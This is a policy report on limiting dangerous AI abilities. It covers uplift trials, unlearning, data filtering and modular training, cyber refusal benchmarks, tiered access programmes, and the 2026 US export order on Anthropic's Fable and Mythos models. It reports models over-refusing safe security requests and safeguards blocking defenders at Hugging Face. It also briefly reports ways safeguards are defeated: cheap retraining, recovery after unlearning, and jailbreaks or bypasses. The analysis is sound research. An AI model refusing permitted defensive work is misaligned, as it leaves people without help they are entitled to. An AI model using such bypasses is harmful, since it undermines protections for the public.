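| People succeed much more often only when they have both | Either one, depending on which is easier to restrict |

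The number of participants a trial needs depends on how large an effect would matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI, researchers would need about 35 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fivefold increase, but about 320 per group to detect a doubling. The Active Site trial was therefore large enough to show that a fivefold uplift from mid-2025 models was very unlikely, but far too small to rule out a doubling.

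Trained biologists would succeed more often without help, so a trial could detect a moderate improvement with fewer participants. But they would be harder to recruit, and METR points out that success is harder to define when experts are designing something new. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money, and proposes running such trials about twice a year, but only for models whose release can be at least partly reversed, which rules out open-weight models.

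Published trials may also give an incomplete picture. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is helping to fund a laboratory study of novices. Its *Latest from the FMF* says that an independent board will review the results and decide whether and when to release them. This is a sensible precaution, but outsiders might never see the most alarming findings as a result.

The laboratory trial cannot show how much 2026 models help novices. Companies launched four new frontier models while it was running, and later ones have corrected some of the mistakes that held its participants back. Better advice may now help novices much more, or the hands-on work may still stop most of them. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use its later Mythos 5 model to develop chemical or biological weapons. The answer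 would also depend on which version people could get. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that its most capable models come in two forms, and that the one for general use has extra safeguards in biology. The laboratory trial was run with such filters switched off.

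## Can dangerous abilities be separated from general ability?

A regulator could restrict a dangerous ability much as export officials restrict a valve on a control list, but only if developers can separate that ability from the rest of the model.

Developers have four main methods, which differ in what they leave in the model's weights.

| Method | How it works | What stays in the weights |
|---|---|---|
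| Refusal training and filters | The developer trains the model to decline some requests, or runs a separate program that blocks them | The whole ability |
| Unlearning | The developer alters a finished model so that it does badly on a subject | Much of the ability, in a suppressed form |
| Data filtering | The developer leaves text on the subject out of training | Whatever the model can work out from other text |
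| Modular training | The developer steers what the model learns about the subject into a separate part | The ability, in a part the developer can switch off or delete |

Refusal training and filters protect hosted models much better than open-weight ones, which anyone can retrain. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200 of computing.

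Unlearning tries to remove an ability from a trained model, but the removal doesn't last. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested one unlearning method and found that a little retraining mostly restored what the method had removed. Preventing a model from learning something seems much easier than removing it afterward.

### Leaving the data out

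In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained without text about biological threats would resist retraining. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. A simple program searched every document for terms associated with biological threats. The stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8 per cent of the main collection. In a milder version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents for the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

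The filtered models did badly on questions that experts had written as harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, but they showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for instance through a search tool, because filtering removes knowledge but leaves the ability to read and reason. This weakness probably matters more for today's agents, which can look things up, than for the small models in the experiment. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested stopped an attacker who could both retrain the model and supply documents.

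Dropping whole documents also throws away harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. This reduced medical ability as much as dropping documents did, with less damage to the abilities they wanted to keep. The effect grew with model size, and in their largest models it slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold, measured in computation.

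A model that lacks knowledge of virology is safer for the public but of little use to a vaccine laboratory. A developer could train a second model for laboratories and a third for security companies, but each combination of subjects needs its own training run, which would be far too expensive for the largest models.

### One module for each subject

Roland and colleagues, most of them at the technology company AE Studio and two at Anthropic, published a possible solution in July 2026. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), produces a single model with removable parts.

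A language model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer contains a large block of weights that processes every token. Roland and colleagues keep this block as the core and add small modules beside it, one for each restricted subject. In their main experiment, each module was a tenth as wide as the core. The layer adds together the outputs of the parts that are switched on:

output = core(input) + m₁ × module₁(input) + m₂ × module₂(input) + …

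Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on.

During training, the label on each batch of text determines which parts learn from it:

- For ordinary text, training updates the core. One time in five, a randomly chosen module is on as well, so that the core learns to work with or without the modules.
- For text about virology, the core and the virology module are both on. Training always updates the module but updates the core only half the time.

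Updating the core more often would make the model better at virology but would also leave more virology knowledge in the core. After training, the provider can switch off the virology module for most users and leave it on for a vaccine laboratory. With four modules, one training run yields 16 combinations of subjects.

To measure how much of a subject remains, Roland and colleagues compare the altered model with an ordinary model trained on everything. They look at loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and calculate a compute ratio:

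compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to reach the altered model's loss ÷ the ordinary model's full training

Suppose the ordinary model trained for 100,000 steps. If the altered model predicts virology papers only as well as the ordinary one did after 60,000 steps, its compute ratio for virology is 0.6. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for every permitted subject and 0 for every removed one.

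The first test of the method used a small model trained on children's stories, with four story topics in modules. The table compares this model with separate models trained on filtered data. The last row gives an example of a removed topic, stories about a deadline.

| Compute ratio | Separate filtered models | One modular model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Topics they kept | 0.96 | 0.95 |
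| A topic they removed | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The modular model did about as well as the filtered ones, but 0.61 is far above 0. A model that has never read a story about a deadline can still predict much of such a story, because it knows English and has read other stories. "Removed" therefore means the model is clearly worse at a subject, though it may still know something about it.

The main experiment used four more realistic fields: virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The models had 800 million parameters and were trained on about 40 million tokens from each field, alongside 16 billion tokens of other text. The modular model again closely matched the filtered ones on ordinary text, on the fields it kept and on the fields that were removed. It took one training run to produce all five versions with the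 modular method, compared with five runs for filtering.

Modules clearly outperformed filtering when the labels were incomplete. With only half the training text labelled, the average compute ratio for removed fields was 0.60 for the modular model and 0.85 for the filtered ones. A filter lets through any unlabelled virology text. Roland and colleagues think that a module, once it has specialised in virology, absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. This could be very useful, because no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

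Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, they did worse on the removed fields relative to ordinary models and stayed close to them on everything else. That is encouraging, because a method that worked only on tiny models would not help with dangerous ones. But they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and one result for the 5-billion-parameter model was out of line with the rest. They have not tested the method on a frontier model.

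The retraining test was also fairly light. Roland and colleagues retrained each model on 512 passages from a removed field, about half a million tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much text. The modular model resisted retraining about as well as the filtered models and much better than the model that had undergone unlearning. Roland and colleagues expect that a more determined attacker would recover part of the ability, even from a filtered model. They used the same 512-passage limit at every model size, so the attack was weaker relative to the larger models, which probably explains part of the improvement with size.

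They measured how well the models predicted text, which may not show whether someone could get useful help from them. They also did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. But if the method works at full scale, regulators would have a new option for open-weight models, which is to let a developer publish the weights only after deleting the virology module. Inspectors could check the deletion by trying to retrain the published model.

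### Why virology is easier to remove than hacking

Data filtering and modular training work only if the dangerous knowledge is in text that most users don't need. Virology meets this condition, since programmers and lawyers rarely need a paper on how a particular virus spreads. The separation is still imperfect, because making vaccines and making weapons draw on some of the same knowledge.

General reasoning may also make up for some of the knowledge that filtering removes. Anthropic tested its Mythos 5 model on a gene therapy task, predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell. The model did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task. This suggests that a strong model could do more with the biology that a filter leaves behind than the small models in the filtering experiments could. It doesn't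 show that filtering would fail, because Mythos 5 was presumably trained on a great deal of biology.

Computer security is much harder to separate, because defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, argues in an interview that any model that writes code must also be able to find flaws, or it could not check that its own code was secure (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*). Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general gains in programming and reasoning, so leaving texts about hacking out of its training data might not have prevented it.

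The modular experiment provides weaker evidence for cyber security than for virology. The cyber module learned from research papers on security, while the core learned from ordinary computer code. Switching off the module made the model worse at predicting security papers, but that doesn't mean the model would be worse at finding a flaw in a program. Roland and colleagues accept that where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly.

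A regulator could plausibly treat detailed virology knowledge as a narrow item that can be removed from some models and kept in others. To control hacking, it would have to look at what people ask for and who they are.

### Judging a request by what it asks for

A provider can't rely on what users say about their purpose, because attackers can lie. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, found that three leading models gave opposite answers to the same request depending on how the user introduced it. They propose ignoring the stated purpose and rating the request itself on five properties:

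- how much of an attack the model would carry out;
- how much harm the attack could do;
- how much expertise the model's response would show;
- how much the response would help a defender;
- how often legitimate users make such a request.

Checking a program for syntax errors, for example, contributes nothing to an attack, and searching it for common security flaws contributes a little. Writing an exploit for those flaws is the main technical work. A model that also finds targets online and runs the exploit against them automates nearly the whole attack.

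Each company could set its own policy based on the ratings. A strict company might answer only requests that carry low risk and offer defenders at least a moderate benefit. But experts don't always agree on the ratings, and a company would need software to assign them. The framework also treats each request separately, so it could miss an attack spread over many requests.

In November 2026, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, tested how well ten current models tell safe requests from risky ones. They built 430 tasks from programs with known flaws and made three separate requests about each program:

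1. Find the flaw and explain it.
2. Write a proof of concept, which shows that the flaw is real, for example by making the program crash.
3. Write an exploit, which uses the flaw to take control or obtain private data.

Every request for an explanation counted as safe, and every request for an exploit counted as risky. Proofs of concept vary, so three security experts scored each one from 1 to 4 by how close it would bring an attacker to a working attack. Scores of 1 and 2 counted as safe. This gave 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

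The scores seem to track how much a proof of concept helps in building an exploit. A DeepSeek model given proofs of concept with a score of 4 turned 26 of 27 into working exploits. It produced 15 working exploits without them. But pairs of experts disagreed about 18 per cent of the time on which side of the line a proof of concept fell, so a model could not match all of them.

Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but also refused between 28 and 62 per cent of the safe ones. The three open-weight models almost never refused, and completed between 59 and 64 per cent of the risky requests. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the safer proofs of concept (93 per cent) than of the riskier ones (76 per cent).

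Saebo and colleagues combine the two kinds of mistake in one score:

refusal quality = share of safe requests answered + share of risky requests refused − 1

A perfect model would score 1, and a model that answered everything or refused everything would score 0. A crude rule of explaining any flaw but never writing a proof of concept or an exploit would score 0.733, even though it ignores how dangerous a particular proof of concept is. The best of the ten models, GPT-6 Astra, scored slightly lower, at 0.724.

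The providers' filters, rather than the models themselves, produced 99.5 per cent of the closed models' refusals, including cases where a filter passed the request to a weaker model. In today's leading hosted models, then, dangerous requests go unanswered mostly because a separate program blocks them, and the ability to answer them remains in the model's weights.

Saebo and colleagues' benchmark treats every exploit as something a model should refuse to write, but penetration testers write exploits for clients who have hired them to do so. Even a perfect filter couldn't distinguish this work from an attack by reading only the request, because the request doesn't establish whether there is a contract.

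### Defenders who were refused

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that offers AI models for download. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff tried to use leading hosted models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. The requests included real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them.

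Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on their own computers, so no stolen passwords left the company. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) pointed out that American safeguards had led an American company to use a Chinese model. According to Saebo and colleagues, the attackers turned out to be OpenAI's agents, which had been taking part in a security evaluation.

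Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but it advised other companies to have a capable model ready to run on their own computers before an attack. Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 40 organisations that promotes open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort for open models. It also blames the government for part of the problem, reporting that the Trump administration made limits on cyber abilities a condition of releasing American models.

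We can't tell from one incident how often defenders meet such refusals. But it is consistent with the high rate of mistaken refusals that Saebo and colleagues measured, and it happened when a delay could have been very harmful.

### Fable and Mythos as one model

Anthropic's main approach is to offer the same model under different safeguards. When it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described them as one underlying model. It offered Fable to everyone and Mythos to a small group of organisations that defend networks or run critical infrastructure.

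Fable runs with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cyber security, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model. When a classifier detected such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Anthropic told the user. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for Mythos users, and planned a programme for biologists that would lift the biology safeguards but keep the cyber ones. A provider can therefore switch access to abilities in each field on or off for different users without having separated those abilities in the model's weights.

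Stamos describes the difference slightly differently, saying that Anthropic also retrained Fable to refuse harmful requests. On either account, the hacking ability remains in Fable's weights, and anyone who stole them would have much the same abilities that Anthropic gives to Mythos users. A control on weights can hardly distinguish the two products, but a control on access can. (The US government covered both in its export order that June.)

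The safeguards take little away from most users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, scored 74.6 per cent and 75.3 per cent on a set of scientific research tasks. When Fable 5 launched, its classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

The safeguards burden a few professions much more than that average suggests. At launch, Fable passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a biologist who paid for Fable mostly got answers from the older model. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes catch harmless requests. It said it had accepted this to release the model sooner and hoped to narrow the safeguards.

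Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around the safeguards on nearly any request. The AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect an attacker in time. To help do this, it keeps customers' requests and the model's answers for 30 days.

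### Who gets fuller access

Tiered access means giving users different abilities according to need and trust. In April 2026, companies disagreed about how many people to include. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that Anthropic was giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations, while OpenAI was offering a less restricted cybersecurity model to a wider group of users who passed its checks. By June, Anthropic had raised its total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

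Since October, security workers have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three tiers. The details come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
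| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | No target |

Individuals must show government ID and may have to take a live photograph of themselves. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their work. Organisations also confirm that they protect their accounts, for instance with a second login step, because a thief who stole a verified account would gain access to the same abilities.

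Red Team applicants also need background checks on staff and evidence of expertise. A testing firm can show its expertise with a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with professional certificates and provide proof of recent work. Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for the top tier. In every tier, it forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, among other things.

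OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks, and Daybreak Red adds advanced testing. Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks, and whether the applicant can strengthen security more widely.

OpenAI also ties the tiers to particular models. Blue users get fewer refusals on some models, but OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on its newest, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only for Red users. Users need further approval for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model. Even approved users must turn on the reduced refusals, and they may not pass their access on to customers.

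Tiered access addresses the problem that CyberDualEval leaves unsolved. A provider can answer a verified penetration tester's request for an exploit when it would refuse the same request from a stranger. Tiered access also reduces the false alarms that make broad screening wasteful, because an alarming request from a verified tester is probably legitimate.

### What exclusion costs

People without verification can still use ordinary models to review code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts. The restrictions affect them most when they need to handle attack code, and the rules exclude some people who have good reasons to do so. Independent researchers find many serious flaws, but neither company lets them apply for the tier that covers the most advanced testing. The newest OpenAI models don't loosen restrictions for Blue users, so a freelance researcher will usually get the same refusals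 as the general public. A new testing firm may have to wait a year for Anthropic's Red Team tier, even if its staff are experts.

According to an October version of the page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company also considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel the applicant to hand over its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. These are sensible precautions against diversion, much like those in export licensing. But a hospital's security contractor in a country with an intrusive government may need access more than an American bank does, and has fewer alternatives.

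Timing is a problem for small organisations. Defense Access now covers the kind of work that Hugging Face needed, but the attackers moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications in two days. A company therefore has to apply before it is attacked. Large firms with security teams will probably do this, but a school or small clinic may first hear of the programme after an attack. It could hire a security firm, but the firm would need separate approval from Anthropic to use the model on a client's behalf.

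Anthropic has tried to reduce some of these burdens. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, it promised $35 million in credits for open-source security work. The credits help volunteers who can't afford the model, but not those who fail the checks.

Developers currently decide who qualifies. Anthropic says it may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Toh and Jain would have public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, set the tiers and decide what evidence each requires. A public body could publish its reasons and hear appeals, which would help applicants whom a company had wrongly rejected. It would probably approve new users more slowly than a company would, and defenders already find the waits too long in an emergency. As a workable compromise, regulators might set the criteria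 and hear appeals while companies carry out the checks.

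## What happened when the United States applied export controls to general models

Under tiered access, a developer decides which customers may use a model's most dangerous abilities. For 18 days in June 2026, the US government used export law to make that decision for Anthropic. Export law controls transfers, but when a foreign customer uses a model on a company's servers, it is unclear whether the company is transferring the weights, access to the running model, or only the answers. A 2025 US rule had largely avoided this question by controlling only the weights.

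### The 2025 entry for model weights

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, shortly before leaving office. The rule added entry 4E091 to the US control list (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). The entry covered the weights of closed models, those whose developers have not published the weights, that were trained with 10^26 or more operations. Companies needed a licence to send these weights to any foreign country. Officials would consider the destination, the model's performance and the security measures the recipient had agreed to.

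The Bureau chose to control the weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. A model's architecture, the design of its calculations, is often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer. The weights come from training on large clusters of advanced chips, so a rival who obtains them can skip that training, the most expensive step. The Bureau also cited intelligence assessments that advanced models could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction.

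Entry 4E091 did not use the "specially designed" and "required" tests that let general-purpose models fall outside older list entries. An exporter only needed to know how much computation was used to train a model and whether its weights were public. This made a general-purpose model almost as easy to classify as a valve, but those two facts did not show whether the particular model was dangerous.

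The rule did not apply to open-weight models. It also let companies headquartered in certain favoured countries receive controlled weights without a licence if they met specified security standards. These companies could not store the weights in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

Other provisions dealt with evasion. According to AGORA's copy of the text, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the control extended to weights that a foreign company trained abroad on controlled chips, and to later fine-tuned versions. The Bureau also told cloud companies to be careful when a customer from outside the favoured countries trained a covered model on their computers, and to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights.

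The entry restricted who could copy a general-purpose model, but it did not cover foreign customers who only sent requests to a hosted one. The Bureau expected American developers to keep some models in data centres abroad so that they could serve foreign customers well.

Exporters never had to comply with the rule, because two days before the compliance date in May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it, calling it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". A year later, the US Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the department had not completed the steps needed to repeal the rule, so it was still legally in effect, although many people had described it as rescinded. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed most of the rule, including entry 4E091, on November 19, 2026, according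 to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

In June 2026, the regulations still contained an entry for the weights of large closed models, but officials had instructions to ignore it. They wanted to stop foreigners from using a model that had never left Anthropic's servers, and the entry would also not have let them do that.

### The order of June 2026

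Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S*. On June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world could receive Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but not permanent residents.

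Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It is a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for something the published rules would otherwise allow, and it takes effect at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it applied to every foreigner who might use either model.

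Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, although the letter did not require it to cut off Americans. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering defensive work. The shutdown also cut off allied governments, which had been using Mythos to look for flaws in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

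On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick 12 questions, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it, and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

Lutnick partly relaxed the order on June 26. Organisations named in an annex could now use Mythos 5 without a licence, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 organisations, all American. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time. Fable 5, the version meant for the general public, remained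 restricted.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on July 1. In return, the company had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

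### Two accounts of the danger

The government and Anthropic agree that somebody found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They disagree about how much it mattered.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the administration's account, given by David Sacks. In his account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, showed that users could bypass the model's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and when it refused, they reluctantly issued the order as a last resort. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

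Anthropic described a narrow bypass that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known of them before Fable's release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same problem. It argued that such a finding should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order at a House hearing in July. He would not confirm that a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted it, and said the government had assessed the risk itself, according to S&P Global (2026). Semafor reports that officials were also worried that Anthropic had already released Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

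The two accounts are partly compatible. A narrow bypass, which works for only a few kinds of request, can still be serious if those requests are for working exploits. Outside testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 before its release, but that did not rule out a narrower one. To settle the matter, an independent tester would need to measure how much the bypass helped an attacker and whether other models gave the same help as easily, but the public accounts contain no such results.

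The quick withdrawal doesn't show how serious the problem was either. Anthropic may have fixed a serious problem in 18 days, or officials may have realised they had overreacted to a small one. Axios could not establish how the company had addressed the government's concerns. If Anthropic was right about other models, the government had a reason to examine those models too, but that would not show that Fable was safe.

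### The legal grounds

The letter cited two grounds (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). One is a regulation that lets the Bureau require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a section of the 2018 export control statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

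The military-intelligence regulation fits the government's concern, but the order was too broad for it. Any intelligence service would want a model that finds flaws and writes exploits, and Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence supported the concern. But the regulation applies to particular countries, while the order treated users in Canada and Japan the same as users in China. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in Harvard Law Review, adds that the letter never explained which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

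Officials could reply that spies use front companies in friendly countries, and that these companies are hard to spot among a general-purpose model's customers. That justifies closer checks on customers, and perhaps on whole categories of them, but is a weak reason to require a licence for every foreigner.

The interim-control provision raises a procedural question. The four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before officials identify an emerging technology. Kessler said at the hearing that the order had not received or needed interagency review, because these letters follow a different process from licence applications. His explanation does not address whether the department met the public notice requirement.

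Both grounds also depend on an export. If a company exports nothing when a foreigner uses its hosted model, the Bureau cannot require a licence for that use on either ground.

### What the order might have controlled

Suppose a Canadian developer asks Fable to review a contract, then uses a bypass to get it to write an exploit. Suppose also that a foreign engineer at Anthropic's California office works directly with Fable's weights. The table shows what would count as an export under each theory if a court accepted that theory.

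| Controlled thing | Contract review | Exploit | Engineer's work with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No export | No export | Export |
| Access to the running model | Export | Export | Export |
| Individual outputs | No export | Possibly an export | No export until the model gives a controlled answer |

Rozenshtein thinks export law fits model weights most cleanly, because the weights are the technology itself. A control on weights would apply to Anthropic's foreign researchers in the United States, but not to ordinary users, under the deemed-export rule, which is based on a person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could bar some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

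Even this theory is incomplete, because the weights count as technology only if some item requires them, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not name such an item. The regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, so its drafters were not thinking of today's AI.

The government could classify the weights as software instead, but it might still be unable to restrict foreign employees' access to them. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which computers run. Weights are arguably closer to object code because people can't read them. This question had not arisen under entry 4E091, which listed weights by name.

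The government most wanted to restrict access to the running model, but that restriction has the weakest legal support. The letter required a licence for the "release" of the model to a foreign national. In a 2016 rule, however, the Bureau explained that a release must reveal controlled technology, and that potential access is not enough. A Fable user types a request and receives an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code.

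The Bureau had taken the same view of cloud computing. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of software was not an export, provided that the customer received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the Bureau's website in June 2026. An agency can change its position, but companies would normally expect it to explain the change publicly.

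The Harvard Law Review essay considers how the government might respond. Officials could argue that access to a hosted model amounts to a release of the technology if users can extract the model's abilities through its answers. A foreign laboratory can distil a hosted model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this.

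The essay responds that programmers can also work backwards from object code to source code, though slowly and imperfectly, and the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be a much more practical way to copy what a product can do. But distillation takes a very large number of requests, so it would justify limits on heavy or coordinated use better than a licence requirement for someone who wants a few contracts reviewed.

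The third theory treats each answer as a possible export. Rozenshtein notes that controlled items include equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer with information needed to develop or use them could therefore be controlled technology, and the user would plainly have received it.

This theory suits a general-purpose model best because it could restrict the exploit and leave the contract review unrestricted. The exemptions that security researchers won after 2013 would also apply. Answers given for vulnerability disclosure or incident response would fall outside the control on intrusion software technology, and the licence exception for cybersecurity items would probably let Anthropic send many other answers to most countries.

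But the letter did not use this theory. It named two models without mentioning outputs or identifying the controlled items they would help someone develop. To use the theory, the government would also have had to justify blocking every answer in advance on the grounds that some might be controlled. Rozenshtein thinks this depends on whether Anthropic's filters work, which was the point in dispute. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the Bureau's own position that potential access is not a release also makes it hard to control answers that do not yet exist.

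Providers would also find it difficult to control outputs individually. A company would have to decide within seconds whether an answer was controlled technology, where the user was from and whether an exception applied. Export classification often takes a specialist much longer. The company would probably use a classifier to block whole subjects instead, and would mistakenly refuse some requests, as hosted models already do.

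Anthropic's possible defences are in tension. The regulations exempt published software, and the Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Fable might qualify because so many people had used it. But the stronger defence is that users never received the software. Courts allow alternative arguments, so a lawyer could make both, but the exemption fits a downloadable model much better than a hosted one.

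According to the essay, sanctions law, which already restricts some cloud services to Russia, would not have been an easy substitute for export controls. It bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model and its answers, and it has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

### The lawsuit and the bill

A court nearly had to rule on the access theory. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued the government on June 23 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Legion had built its product on Fable 5. It claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the export control statute (MLex, 2026, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*). It asked the court to cancel the order and forbid its enforcement.

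Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question. An 18-day order can badly damage a small company and still end before a court decides whether it was lawful.

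The threat of another letter remains. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the Bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the voluntary process in the June 2 executive order. A developer deciding whether to cooperate has to take that threat seriously, even if its lawyers think the Bureau would lose in court.

Congress could settle the question of authority. In January 2026, five months before the order, the House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 votes to 22. The bill would add "remote access" to the activities that the export control statute covers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network, from somewhere other than the item's location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

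The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, still lists it there. It will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

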